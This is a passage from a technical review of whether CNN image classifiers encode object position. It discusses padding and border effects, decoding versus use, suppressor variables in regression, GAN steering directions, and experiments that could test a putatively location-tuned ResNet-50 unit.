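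This result reduces one doubt about the frozen ResNet-18 that Islam and colleagues tested on black grids, because it shows that positional information in trained classifiers is not limited to objects on an empty canvas. However, telling quadrants apart is a coarse test. The blocks of CORnet-S also produce feature maps, and a decoder can weight each cell of a map separately, so the result does not show that location would still be decodable after global average pooling.

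### Networks trained to estimate position

In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared networks trained to estimate spatial properties, such as an object's position, with networks trained to identify the object. They used a 3D graphics engine to generate up to 100 million pictures, each with one object in a random position and pose on a random background. They then trained copies of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on the same pictures for different tasks. Some copies estimated the object's horizontal and vertical position, some its distance or rotation, and others named its category (out of 117) or the exact object model (out of 548).

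To compare the networks, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the activations of two networks for the same pictures, with one row per picture, one column per unit and every column's mean subtracted. In its simplest form, the measure is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

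The networks trained for different tasks were very similar in their early and middle layers, often no more different than two networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights. They diverged in the last group of layers, and those trained on rotation diverged most.

Xie and colleagues attribute part of the similarity to variation in the training images. When objects appear in many positions, a network trained to name them also learns to represent position better, rather than becoming insensitive to it. This is compatible with the high invariance scores of networks trained on objects all over the canvas, because training can make the change in activations when an object moves both smaller and more consistent.

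CKA is poorly suited to showing what happens to position in particular. Suppose that one network has two units, a and 0.3x, and another has only a, where x is horizontal position, a is some property unrelated to position, and both have a variance of 1. Their CKA is 1/√(1 + 0.3⁴), or about 0.996 out of a maximum of 1, although a decoder could recover x exactly from the first network and not at all from the second. Networks with highly similar middle layers can therefore still differ greatly in how easy position is to decode from those layers. Likewise, the divergence in the last layers doesn't show that classifiers lose position there.

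### What a decoder can read and what the classifier uses

Decoding accuracy measures what an outside regression can extract from the activations, not how the network uses them. Suppose the classifier in the invented example computes its score for "pug" from the third unit alone, S = r₃. Moving the dog one step to the right raises the first two units by 1 and leaves the third unchanged. The decoder recovers the movement exactly, but the score does not change. The same can happen in ResNet-50, where many changes to r leave every class score unchanged.

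Networks trained for quite different tasks can predict brain recordings almost equally well, so a network's similarity to the brain does not show what information it uses either. Xie and colleagues scored their networks on how well they predict recordings from the ventral stream. A ResNet-50 trained only to estimate distance, with a single output, scored 0.399, and one trained on 117 categories scored 0.412.

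Researchers studying the brain can check a readout against behaviour. In *Simple Learned Weighted Sums of Inferior Temporal Neuronal Firing Rates*, Majaj, Hong and colleagues (2015) measured how well people did on 64 tests of object recognition and found that weighted sums of firing rates in IT accurately predicted their performance. A readout that predicts which tests people find hard is a better candidate for what the brain uses than one that is merely accurate. An image classifier does not output a position, so a position decoder cannot be checked against comparable behaviour. Only the classifier's class scores can show whether position affects its decisions.

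The third eLife reviewer proposed a stronger test, in which a network performs a spatial task with its tuned units disabled to see whether its performance drops. Luo and colleagues removed units only from the regression's input and left the network intact. Islam and colleagues came closer to the reviewer's test by silencing position channels, but this also removes any other information those channels carry.

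When position is spread over many units, a researcher would want to remove it from r and leave everything else in place. Deleting the direction of the decoder's weights, an obvious way to do this, can mislead. In the example, the weights are v = (½, ½, −½), and removing that direction from r changes the third unit from A + B to A + B + ⅔x. The score for "pug" now depends on the dog's position, which it did not before, so an experimenter who saw the score change could wrongly conclude that the classifier had been using position.

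The direction to remove is the one along which the activations change when the dog moves, here g = (1, 1, 0). Subtracting xg from r leaves (A, B, A + B) and does not change the score. For ResNet-50, a researcher could estimate g by sliding many different dogs across plain backgrounds and averaging the change in r per pixel of movement. If subtracting xg then left the class scores almost unchanged, the classifier would be using little of that part of the positional signal, even if a regression could recover position from it accurately.

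## Position as a by-product of image borders and training pictures

According to the by-product account, the positional information in r comes from the zeros that pad an image's borders and from training photographs that show objects in typical places.

### How the border's effect reaches the middle

Suppose a picture has five cells in a row, with an object in one cell (value 1) and zeros in the rest. The filter (1,1,1) adds each cell to its two neighbours, and zero padding keeps the output at five cells. Three positions of the filter cover an object in the middle cell, so the output sums to 3. Only two positions cover an object in an end cell, because the filter is never centred outside the picture, so the output sums to 2. After a second layer with the same filter, the sum is 5, 8 or 9 for an object in the first, second or third cell.

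| Filter and number of layers | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1), one layer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| (1,1,1), two layers | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| (1,1,0), one layer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (1,1,0), two layers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| (1,1,0), four layers | 16 | 15 | 11 | 5 | 1 |

Dividing each sum by five gives the average that pooling would produce, which depends on the object's position. On a grid that wraps around, the sum would be 3 after one layer and 9 after two, wherever the object was. Each layer also extends the border's effect one cell further inward.

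The output of the filter (1,1,1) shows how far the object is from the nearest edge, but not which edge that is. If a filter has weights (a, b, c) on the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour, its outputs sum to a + b for an object at the left end and b + c for one at the right end, so they can distinguish left from right only if a ≠ c. The filter (1,1,0) meets this condition, and after four layers its sum falls steadily from the left edge to the right, a trend that strides alone could not produce.

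### Reading a map of positions from a frozen classifier

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for positional information in networks trained on ImageNet. They froze the weights, resized feature maps from five depths to a common grid, and trained a single 3×3 convolution, without padding, to turn the maps into a grey-scale image. The target image was the same for every photograph. In the horizontal version, it brightens steadily from left to right.

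They trained this readout on 10,533 photographs and tested it on others by measuring the rank correlation between the predicted map and the target. A correlation of 1 means the readout put all the pixels in the right order.

| Target and test pictures | Readout without a network | With VGG-16 | With ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal, natural photographs | .012 | .742 | .933 |
| Horizontal, plain white | .0 | .873 | .994 |
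| Vertical, natural photographs | .131 | .816 | .951 |

A plain white picture has nothing to distinguish left from right, so the position signal must come from the networks themselves. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) fed an all-zero picture to a traffic-light detector. The first layer's average output was the same everywhere, but the second layer's had a visible border one cell wide, which grew thicker in later layers. The border appears because the first layer adds constants that make its output nonzero, so the zeros padding the next layer's input create an artificial edge.

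Depth also affects the position maps. When VGG-16's blocks were used one at a time, the horizontal correlation was .101 for the first block and .344, .472, .610 and .657 for the second through fifth. The number of channels grows from 64 in the first block to 512 in the fourth and fifth, which could account for some of the rise, but the fifth block scored higher than the fourth with the same number of channels.

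These correlations show that a cell's activations carry information about that cell's own position, but not that any activations record the dog's position, since the target map is the same wherever the dog is. A map of cell positions has the same average for every image, so it adds no position information to r unless a later channel combines it with evidence of a dog.

One channel is enough to do this. Let a(p) be the address of cell p, from 1 to 5, and let o(p) be 1 in the dog's cell and 0 elsewhere. A filter that looks at one cell at a time can compute

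f(p) = max(10·o(p) + a(p) − 10, 0)

This value equals the address in the dog's cell and zero in every other cell, so its average is the dog's position divided by five, which makes it a perfect location-tuned unit. The position-map experiment shows that ordinary classifiers contain the components for such a unit, but it does not show that training combines them.

### Is padding really the source?

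Islam, Jia and Bruce removed all padding from VGG-16 to test whether the positional signal comes from padding. The horizontal correlation fell from .742 to .381. However, they kept weights that had been trained with padding, so some of the drop may reflect general damage to the network's features.

Removing padding also shrinks the feature maps, because each of VGG-16's 13 layers of 3×3 filters then trims two cells from the width and height. With the 224-pixel pictures used here, the last block's maps measure 2×2 cells before its final pooling step, instead of 14×14. That leaves almost no room for a position map in the block that had given the best one.

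Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, answered the first objection by training a separate network for each kind of padding. Each network was a VGG-5, a small five-layer classifier, and they fitted the readout to its last layer.

| Padding during training and testing | Horizontal correlation |
|---|---|
| Zeros | .406 |
| Circular (the picture wraps around) | .296 |
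| Repeats the outermost cells | .218 |
| Mirrors the cells near the edge | .212 |
| None | .204 |

This is better evidence because every network was tested under the conditions in which it was trained. The correlation is roughly twice as high with zero padding as without it. The correlation of .204 that remains without padding shows that padding is not the only source of positional information, at least when position is read from feature maps.

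Islam, Kowal and colleagues suggest that a visible seam explains the result for circular padding. A grid that wraps around has no border, but the left side of a street photograph doesn't continue its right side, so wrapping creates a seam. This is consistent with the proof that pooling removes position, because the proof covers only shifts of the whole wrapped picture, including the seam.

### Why top and left can differ from bottom and right

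The filter in the toy example had to be asymmetric to distinguish left from right. Training could produce such a filter for many reasons, and Alsallakh and colleagues found that one is image size, which can make a filter miss the zeros on one side. Suppose a filter three cells wide moves two cells at a time over a row of four cells, a to d, with a zero at each end. It covers (0,a,b) and (b,c,d) but never reaches the zero on the right. With a fifth cell, e, it covers (0,a,b), (b,c,d) and (d,e,0), so it reaches both zeros.

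ResNets have five layers that each roughly halve the grid's width and height. These layers use the padding equally on opposite sides only if the picture's width and height are one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225. In ResNets trained at the standard size of 224, they use the padding only at the top and left, and some of the average filters near them were clearly lopsided. Training at 225 pixels made the average filters much more symmetric.

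VGG-16 shrinks its grid without padding, so a 224-pixel picture causes no uneven padding. Its horizontal correlation of .742 therefore cannot depend on uneven padding, but such padding might help explain why ResNet-152 did better.

Uneven padding could also be relevant to unit 278. The unit distinguishes the upper left of the picture from the lower right, and the shift that Wehrheim and colleagues found runs along the same diagonal, regardless of the sign of their measurement. This may be a coincidence. Repeating their analysis with a ResNet-50 trained at 225 pixels would be an easy way to find out.

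Border artifacts caused the traffic-light detector to give a clearly visible traffic light a score of only 7% when the light fell within a horizontal band near the top of the picture. When Alsallakh and colleagues moved the scene up or down, the score recovered. Retraining the detector with mirrored instead of zero padding raised its average precision from 49.58% to 57% under the usual standard, which requires a correct box to have an overlap of at least half.

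The effect on classification was much smaller. Alsallakh and colleagues retrained five ImageNet classifiers at 225 pixels, adding a constant row and column to the pictures so that they contained no new information. Accuracy rose in all five by between 0.30 and 0.61 percentage points, with ResNet-50 going from 75.65% to 76.01%. The change in padding may not be the only reason, because the larger input also increases a ResNet's final feature maps from 49 cells to 64. Alsallakh and colleagues expect classification to be less sensitive to edge effects, since most objects in ImageNet are far from the edges.

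### What happens when location predicts the class

A classifier uses position when doing so helps during training. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that a network with a single convolutional layer could learn to tell which of two opposite corners of a picture a patch was in, although the patch was identical in both. With deeper networks, location was still readable when the object was 128 pixels from the border. The centre of a 224-pixel picture is 112 pixels from the nearest edge, so the border's influence can reach every part of it.

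Kayhan and van Gemert also devised a task in which position was irrelevant but happened to predict the answer. The network had to classify pictures by whether a red patch was to the left or right of a green one. During training, one arrangement always appeared in the upper part of the picture and the other in the lower part. On test pictures that kept this pattern, a network with zero padding was 99.8% accurate. When they swapped the positions of the two arrangements, accuracy fell to 8.4%.

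The network scored 8.4%, where guessing would have scored about 50%. This means that it mostly relied on height in the picture and gave the opposite answer when the heights changed. If it had learned the order of the colours, its score would have stayed high, and if the new locations had only confused it, its score should have been near 50%. The result is direct evidence that a convolutional network can base its decisions on position, although position was a far better clue in these artificial pictures than it is in real photographs.

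Kayhan and van Gemert's remedy, for a filter three cells wide, is to pad with two zeros on each side instead of one. In the five-cell example, the output then has seven cells, and the filter covers the object at three positions even when the object is in an end cell. The sum is therefore always 3, and the object's contribution to the average no longer depends on its position. But wider padding also makes the border easier to detect, which can make the cells' addresses easier to read. When Islam, Jia and Bruce fitted their readout directly to pictures, without a network, the horizontal correlation rose from .274 with one ring of zeros to .397 with two.

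### Where photographers put things

An object's position may help a classifier label ImageNet photographs. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the dog's face. They also ran statistical tests on all the ImageNet categories and found strong biases in the position and size of objects.

A classifier might use position because objects of some classes are centred more often than others. Suppose, hypothetically, that the object is near the centre in 90% of terrier photographs and 60% of photographs of another class. A central position then multiplies the odds of "terrier" over the other class by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and an off-centre position divides them by 4. A network that can detect position from the image borders can lower its training error by adjusting its scores accordingly. Random cropping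 weakens this clue by moving objects around, but does not remove it.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers do something similar. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) reports that at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep CNNs specialise in detecting padding, and that the networks use this to adjust their initial leaning towards or away from most classes. Padding mostly counted as evidence against finely divided classes such as animals. The paper suggests that photographers may frame animals more carefully, which keeps the important parts away from the edge, or that the network may use the border as a landmark to memorise unusual training pictures. The first explanation would connect the two sources of the by-product account, because the border would provide the signal and the framing of the photographs would make it useful.

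Photographs can also make a unit appear tuned to position without any border effect. If dogs low in the frame tend to have more sky above them, a unit that responds to sky will be correlated with the dog's height in the picture. A regression fitted to ordinary photographs could then use sky to estimate the dog's position. The readout without a network scored .131 on the vertical map with natural photographs but 0 on plain black or white pictures, which is slight evidence of this. Sliding a dog across a plain background would identify such a unit, because the unit's activation would not change.

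### Can a classifier do without the border?

Some results in *Position, Padding and Predictions* suggest that naming an object does not require positional information from the border. The networks had to name the object in a small CIFAR-10 photograph that occupied one cell of a grid. In one group of networks, the BagNets, each cell of the final feature map depends on only a small part of the image, which for BagNet-33 is a square at most 33 pixels wide. The central photograph in a 5×5 grid is 64 pixels from the edge, so the border cannot influence the features computed from it.

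| Network, black background | Naming the object (accuracy, %) | Labelling its pixels (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.1 | 70.1 |
| BagNet-33 | 82.7 | 30.4 |

BagNet-33 classified objects almost as well as ResNet-50 but was much worse at marking their locations. Classification on these grids is therefore unlikely to depend on information about the object's distance from the border.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues themselves lean towards the opposite view, based on networks trained without padding. On a white background, these networks matched padded ones on small grids but did much worse on large ones. With a 13×13 grid, accuracy was 24.9% without padding and 79.7% with it. Islam, Kowal and colleagues attribute this gap to the loss of positional information. But on a black background, the network without padding still scored 78.8%. They argue that the black surroundings serve as padding,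 but point out that a background of any other colour creates spurious activity along the photograph's edges. In a 13×13 grid, the photograph fills only 1/169 of the picture, so this activity could easily outweigh the response to the object. The BagNet comparison is easier to interpret because it changes the size of the network's receptive fields and leaves the padding in place.

### How small shifts change the answer

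Azulay and Weiss's experiments suggest that the changes in a classifier's output when a picture moves by one pixel are mostly an effect of strides, although they are often cited as proof that classifiers are sensitive to position. When they trained a small CNN without strides on CIFAR-10, its predictions did not change under one-pixel shifts, and its accuracy of about 80% was similar to that of the version with strides. A unit whose activation rises steadily as a dog crosses a 224-pixel frame would in any case change very little over one pixel.

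Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, proposed BlurPool to keep small patterns from being lost between the cells that a stride retains. Azulay and Weiss found that it helped only partly. When they placed shrunken photographs on a black canvas, a one-pixel shift still changed the predictions of networks with BlurPool in about 15% of cases.

They illustrate the reason with a single 1 in a row of seven cells. Blurring with the weights (1,4,6,4,1) and keeping every other cell gives (0,4,4,0). If the 1 starts one cell further left, the result is (1,6,1,0). Both rows add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5 and sets the rest to zero, the sums become 0 and 6. Blurring therefore preserves the average only if no nonlinear step follows, and every convolutional classifier has nonlinear steps in its later layers.

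A shift is also less likely to change a network's answer when the picture resembles those it was trained on. For 1,000 test photographs, Azulay and Weiss measured how closely the activations in ResNet-50's penultimate layer matched those for the ten most similar training pictures. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer when the match was close, but changed it nearly 30% of the time when the match was poor, even though they had cropped all the pictures in the same way as the training photographs. They conclude that a network learns to tolerate shifts only in pictures like those it has seen. The network may also be less confident about unfamiliar pictures, so that a smaller change in activation could change its answer. This is unlikely to be the only reason, because the winning class's probability also changed more, on average, when the match was poor.

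Testing location-tuned units with small pictures of dogs on a black canvas may exaggerate the effect of position, because the network has learned the least tolerance to shifts in such unusual images.

### Learning to tolerate larger shifts

Large shifts are more relevant to a steady position signal. To study them, researchers usually train a network on objects in one part of the image and test it on the same objects in other parts. According to *CNNs Can Learn To Be Invariant To Translation*, CNNs in many such studies did no better than chance at the new positions.

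Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2021), in *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, found two ways to avoid this failure. They trained VGG-16 to classify 24 unfamiliar 3D objects, each 40 pixels wide and shown in one place on a 224-pixel canvas. The standard network recognised the objects reliably in new places only if it had first learned to classify other pictures in varied positions. Adding global average pooling also worked, without any earlier training.

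People needed no special preparation. They learned to sort the same objects into two groups while looking straight at them. When an object later appeared for a tenth of a second 9 degrees to the side, they still sorted it correctly at least 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The success of pooling suggests that border effects have a limited influence on classification. Pooled values can reveal an object's location, as GAPNet showed, but a pooled network that had seen an object in only one place could still classify it correctly in others. Positional information dominated in Kayhan and van Gemert's test with red and green patches, where the training pictures made it a reliable clue.

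*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* extends the comparison to photographs from 160 ImageNet classes. Like AlexNet, the standard VGG-16 ends in fully connected layers that weight each cell of the feature map separately. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared it with three variants and shifted the test pictures by up to 50 pixels in each direction.

| Version of VGG-16 | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean loss compared with the unshifted picture |
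|---|---|---|
| Standard ending | .64 | .09 |
| Pooling replaces the fully connected ending | .664 | .06 |
| Pooled values from several depths | .636 | .05 |
| Pooling added, but cell-by-cell weights kept | .67 | .09 |

Pooling reduced the loss by a third or more, but only where it replaced the cell-by-cell weights. The classifier in the last variant could still use those weights, and its loss was as large as the standard network's.

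The pooled networks still lost five or six percentage points on average. Objects leaving the frame can explain little of this loss, because anything that left one side of a test picture came back on the other, and a centred object usually stayed whole. Strides explain some of it, since the paper found the periodic bands they produce. Zero padding inside the network and training on centred objects could explain the rest, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

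VGG-16 dates from 2014, so these figures are weak evidence about the classifiers in use today. Results for newer image models suggest that scale has not solved the problem. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that shifting the camera's view by one pixel significantly changed leading models' representations of about 40% of test pictures. These models include open-CLIP, trained on some two billion captioned pictures, and DINO-v2, a vision transformer trained without labels.

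Shifman and Weiss also tested networks built to withstand wrapped shifts, such as Chaman and Dokmanić's. A realistic one-pixel shift, in which a new strip of scenery enters on one side and an old one leaves on the other, could still fool them 11% of the time. Shifman and Weiss's proposed method brought the rate for leading models below 5% but lowered accuracy by about 1%. These one-pixel tests don't show whether the activations of pooled units in a recent convolutional classifier still rise or fall steadily as an object crosses the frame, as a location-tuned unit's would have to.

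## Whether the tuning belongs to the classifier or to the image generator

Wehrheim and colleagues changed unit 278 and found that the generated picture moved. A tuning curve would instead show that the unit's activation changes when the dog moves. Their evidence depends on a regression, an image generator and an affine fit, any of which can produce a shift unrelated to how the unit responds to position.

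### How a regression can give weight to the wrong unit

Suppose that unit 1 carries the dog's horizontal position x plus some noise n, and that unit 2 carries the same noise alone:

r₁ = x + n, r₂ = n

The best linear readout of position is r₁ − r₂, which equals x exactly. In a linking network fitted to these units, the row of M that sets the dog's position therefore has the weights 1 and −1. Raising unit 1 by one step moves the generated dog one step to the right, and raising unit 2 by one step moves it one step to the left, even though unit 2 has a flat tuning curve because its activation does not depend on x.

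A trained ResNet-50 gives the same activations every time it receives the same picture, so the noise has to come from some other property of the picture, such as its brightness. Raising unit 2 then makes the picture brighter and moves the dog left, because brightness alone would raise both units and the dog has to move to keep unit 1 at its old value. The regression correctly finds the picture in which unit 2 is higher and unit 1 is unchanged, but that picture doesn't show what unit 2 responds to.

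Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, use this example for brain recordings, where the shared noise might be a heartbeat. They warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. Nonzero weights on both channels show only that at least one carries the signal. In their second example, two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel. That channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and the best weighted sum of the two channels reaches 0.92 by giving the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first.

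A variable like unit 2 is called a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in image classification. Limiting the regression to a few nonzero weights does not solve the problem, because the best predictions may still need the suppressor, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out.

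Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived how several explanation methods treat a suppressor variable. The partial dependence plot, one of these methods, resembles Wehrheim and colleagues' procedure because it varies one feature and averages the model's output over the others. If the noise has a variance of 0.8 in the informative feature and 0.5 in the suppressor, and the correlation between the two is c, the suppressor's slope is −c√(0.8/0.5) times that of the informative feature. At c = 0.8, the two slopes are almost equal in size and opposite in sign. Methods that set a feature to zero also assigned importance to the suppressor, so experiments that silence channels have a similar weakness.

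It is less clear how often this happens in practice. In simulations based on recordings from the surface of the brain, features without any signal were unlikely to get a high weight in most cases. But a search through 2,048 units for the one that moves the picture furthest could easily pick out an exception.

The opposite error, missing a unit that carries position, is also possible. If unit 1 carried position alone and unit 2 carried position plus brightness, the best readout of position would give unit 2 no weight. Raising unit 2 would brighten the picture without moving the dog, even though unit 2's activation would rise whenever a dog moved to the right. Similarly, if 100 units each carried position plus an equal amount of independent variation, least squares would give each a weight of 1/101, so raising one of them alone would hardly move the dog. If the distributed account is right,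 changing one unit at a time will miss most of the units that carry position.

Haufe and colleagues propose a remedy for linear models. For a single readout x̂, it amounts to replacing each unit's weight by a covariance,

a_j = Cov(r_j, x̂)

which is zero for the brightness unit in the first example and positive for both units in the second. Wehrheim and colleagues could apply the same idea by fitting their regression in the other direction, from the latent code to the activations. They would then need to know which direction in the latent space moves the dog.

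### Directions in a generator that move the picture

Such directions exist in other generators. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, searched for a single vector d that shifts any picture. They minimised

E ‖G(z + αd) − shift(G(z), α)‖²

where G(z) is the picture that the generator draws from latent code z, and shift moves that picture by a distance α. The average runs over many codes and distances, and leaves out the strip of picture that the shift exposes. Their main generator was BigGAN, which, like StyleGAN-XL, learned from ImageNet.

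One vector worked across classes, but it could move objects only so far. Objects were mostly centred near the middle of the frame, and adding the vector moved their most common position to anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7 of the picture's width or height. Vertical shifts of more than 150 pixels began to make the pictures unrealistic. Objects could move further in classes where their positions varied more in the training photographs, although the correlation was modest (0.28 for horizontal shifts and 0.39 for vertical ones).

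Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations*, reached a similar result by another method. They shifted BigGAN's pictures in small steps, searched for the latent code that best reproduced each shifted picture, and fitted a direction to the resulting paths. Directions fitted to ten object categories also worked for ten others. The direction for vertical position relied more on one of the later parts of the latent code than the direction for horizontal position did. They suspect this is because moving a picture up or down also moves the horizon in the background.

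A direction that moves an object can therefore change other things. When Jahanian and colleagues moved a daisy down, BigGAN filled the space above it with sky, and when they moved it up, BigGAN filled the space below with grass. Conversely, *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) reports that directions meant only to enlarge an object also shifted it.

There is less evidence about the StyleGAN family. Jahanian and colleagues repeated their experiments with the original StyleGAN, moving through w space as Wehrheim and colleagues do. They could change colours without altering the rest of the picture, but shifting or zooming did not preserve the object's exact shape. If StyleGAN-XL behaves the same way, moving a dog will also reshape it slightly, so a unit that responds to shape could produce the same change in the picture as one that responds to position.

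A unit can also shift the picture because it responds to something correlated with position. Suppose standing dogs appear lower in generated pictures than dogs in close-up, with a correlation of 0.5 between standing and low position. Suppose also that one unit responds only to standing and no other unit carries information about position. The regression will then predict a position half a standard deviation lower for each standard deviation increase in the unit's activation. Raising the activation will move every dog down, even though moving a standing dog would not change the unit's activation. Breed could have the same effect if photographers frame some breeds differently.

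This explanation works best when r contains little positional information. If other units encoded the dog's position accurately, the regression would use them and give the standing unit almost no weight for position. The movement that Wehrheim and colleagues found could therefore occur even if pooling had removed all positional information, as the argument for an ideal network predicts it would.

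### Combinations of activations that no picture produces

Wehrheim and colleagues keep each unit within the range they observed for it, but a combination of ordinary values can still be impossible. If two units each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, the difference between them has a standard deviation of only √(2 − 1.9), or about 0.32. Raising one unit by 2 without changing the other shifts this difference by more than six of its standard deviations. The regression must then extrapolate to activations unlike any in its training data, and the generator may still produce a plausible image of a dog from the result.

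Wehrheim and colleagues accounted for this problem in another analysis. They searched for changes to r that would switch the classifier's judgement from one breed to another, passed the resulting pictures back through the classifier, and reported only directions that the model could reach. These directions generally changed many units at once.

Wehrheim and colleagues also passed pictures back through ResNet-50 after changing single units, but in that test they reported the probability of the original class. Some units changed the average probability for a breed by more than 0.15, though no single unit had so large an effect on Border Collies. This shows that the altered pictures affect the classifier's answers, but it doesn't show whether the unit itself took the value they had set or whether other units caused the change in probability.

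### Growth and turning heads

The affine fit can also turn a change of shape into an apparent shift. If a dog turns its head, the matching points on its eyes and snout move. Because the fit averages over all the matches, the whole picture seems to shift, although the dog has stayed where it was.

Measuring the dog separately from its background would not remove this error completely. If the dog grows while its paws stay on the ground, its centre rises even if the unit encodes size. The dog's edges are more informative than its centre. The table gives three invented changes to a dog whose head is on the right, with movements in pixels.

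| Change | Left edge | Right edge | Top edge | Bottom edge | Midpoint between edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog moves | 10 right | 10 right | 10 down | 10 down | 10 right, 10 down |
| The dog grows to the right and downwards | 0 | 20 right | 0 | 20 down | 10 right, 10 down |
| The snout turns further to the right | 0 | 20 right | 0 | 0 | 10 right |

Opposite edges move by the same amount only when the dog itself moves. Wehrheim and colleagues' body-part labels would be enough to find the edges. Jahanian and colleagues made a related distinction with an object detector, measuring zoom by the area of the box around an object and shift by the box's centre.

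### What the existing checks answer

The most obvious defence of the method is the accuracy of the full cycle, from picture to r and back to a picture, but this accuracy supports M as a whole and is only weak evidence for any one column. In the two-unit example, the cycle recovers position perfectly even though changing the brightness unit also moves the dog.

When units are correlated, quite different matrices can reconstruct the pictures about equally well. If the rest of the layer predicts 95% of a unit's variance, the sampling variance of that unit's weights is 20 times as large as it would be for an uncorrelated unit. Fitting M separately to two halves of the 25,000 training pairs would show whether the column for unit 278 has a similar direction in both fits.

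The similar results from the two nonlinear linking networks suggest that a linear link is adequate for reconstruction. But these networks also predict the latent code from the activations, and Haufe and colleagues note that nonlinear models are just as hard to interpret as linear ones. Wehrheim and colleagues trained one of the networks to reproduce the ten main axes of variation in w with extra accuracy. If horizontal and vertical position contribute little to those axes, a close match along them is weak evidence that the network recovers position.

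The shift to the lower right was consistent across starting pictures, so it is unlikely to have been an accident of one picture or of a few bad matches. However, the linear link adds the same vector to every latent code, and the work on BigGAN shows that one vector can shift objects from many classes. Some consistency was therefore likely for any unit whose column has a large component along a direction that shifts objects, whatever the unit responds to.

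### Experiments that could decide the question

The most direct test is to record unit 278's activation while shifting real photographs across a plain canvas. A researcher could paste 96 × 96 pixel photographs of dogs onto a 224 × 224 pixel canvas and move them in steps of 32 pixels. This gives five positions in each direction, or 25 in all, without cutting off any part of the dog or changing how it lines up with the network's strides. If unit 278 is location-tuned, its average activation should rise or fall steadily from the upper left to the lower right for most dogs. Repeating the test with different crops of larger photographs would show whether the trend holds in natural scenes.

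This test needs no generator, regression or affine fit. The table shows how it would separate the invented units from the earlier examples.

| What the unit carries | Does the picture move when only this unit changes? | Does the unit change when only the dog moves? |
|---|---|---|
| Position and brightness, alongside a unit for brightness | Yes | Yes |
| Brightness, alongside a unit for position and brightness | Yes | No |
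| Standing, in a layer without positional information | Yes | No |
| Position and brightness, alongside a unit for position | No | Yes |

Part of this test is possible with generated pictures. In the supplement, Wehrheim and colleagues moved through the latent space from one breed to another while keeping the viewpoint similar, fed the pictures to the classifier and looked for the units that changed most. These units encoded features such as colour and ear shape. Moving along a direction that shifts the dog instead would show which units respond to the shift without using M, though the pictures would still come from the generator.

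A second test would pass the altered picture back through ResNet-50 and record all 2,048 units. Unit 278 should change by roughly the intended amount, and the others should change no more than they do when an unaltered r goes through the cycle. If unit 278 stays the same, the altered picture does not show what the unit responds to. If many other units change, the altered r was probably one that no picture produces. Passing would not be sufficient, though. The brightness unit would pass, because a brighter picture shifted to the left raises unit 2 and leaves unit 1 unchanged.

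Comparing unit 278's column of M with randomly chosen columns, scaled to the same length, would show how unusual the unit is. This baseline is stricter than random directions in the latent space, because each column already points towards changes that accompany a unit's activity. If dozens of columns out of a few hundred shift the picture as far and as consistently, there is no need to explain the result by anything specific to unit 278.

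Repeating the analysis with another generator would test whether the shift depends on StyleGAN-XL. BigGAN suits this test because its latent code has only 128 numbers, apart from the class, and researchers have already found the directions that shift its pictures. One could fit a new linking network from ResNet-50 to BigGAN and compute the cosine between the column for unit 278 and the shift direction. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero, so a value of 0.4 would be hard to attribute to chance. But both generators learned from ImageNet photographs, so if standing dogs tend to be lower in the frame in those photographs, the same misleading correlation could appear in both.

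### How stricter measures change claims about single units

A unit could pass all of these tests and still respond only weakly to position. Research on units that seem to detect particular objects shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined several thousand AlexNet units using 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly.

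One unit in layer fc6 looked like a detector for monarch butterflies because 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed a monarch. Its precision of 0.98 was well above the 0.75 that an earlier study had required for an object detector. But the collection contained 1,241 photographs of monarchs, so a threshold that includes only those top 60 photographs misses about 95% of the monarchs. Gale and colleagues also tried the threshold that best balanced the share of monarch photographs above it with the share of other photographs below it. More than 99% of the photographs above that threshold did not show a monarch.

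Both results are possible because monarch butterflies make up less than 0.2% of the photographs. If 5% of the other photographs exceeded a threshold, that would be about 36,000 images. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than in other classes, which is a much weaker claim than saying it detects monarch butterflies.

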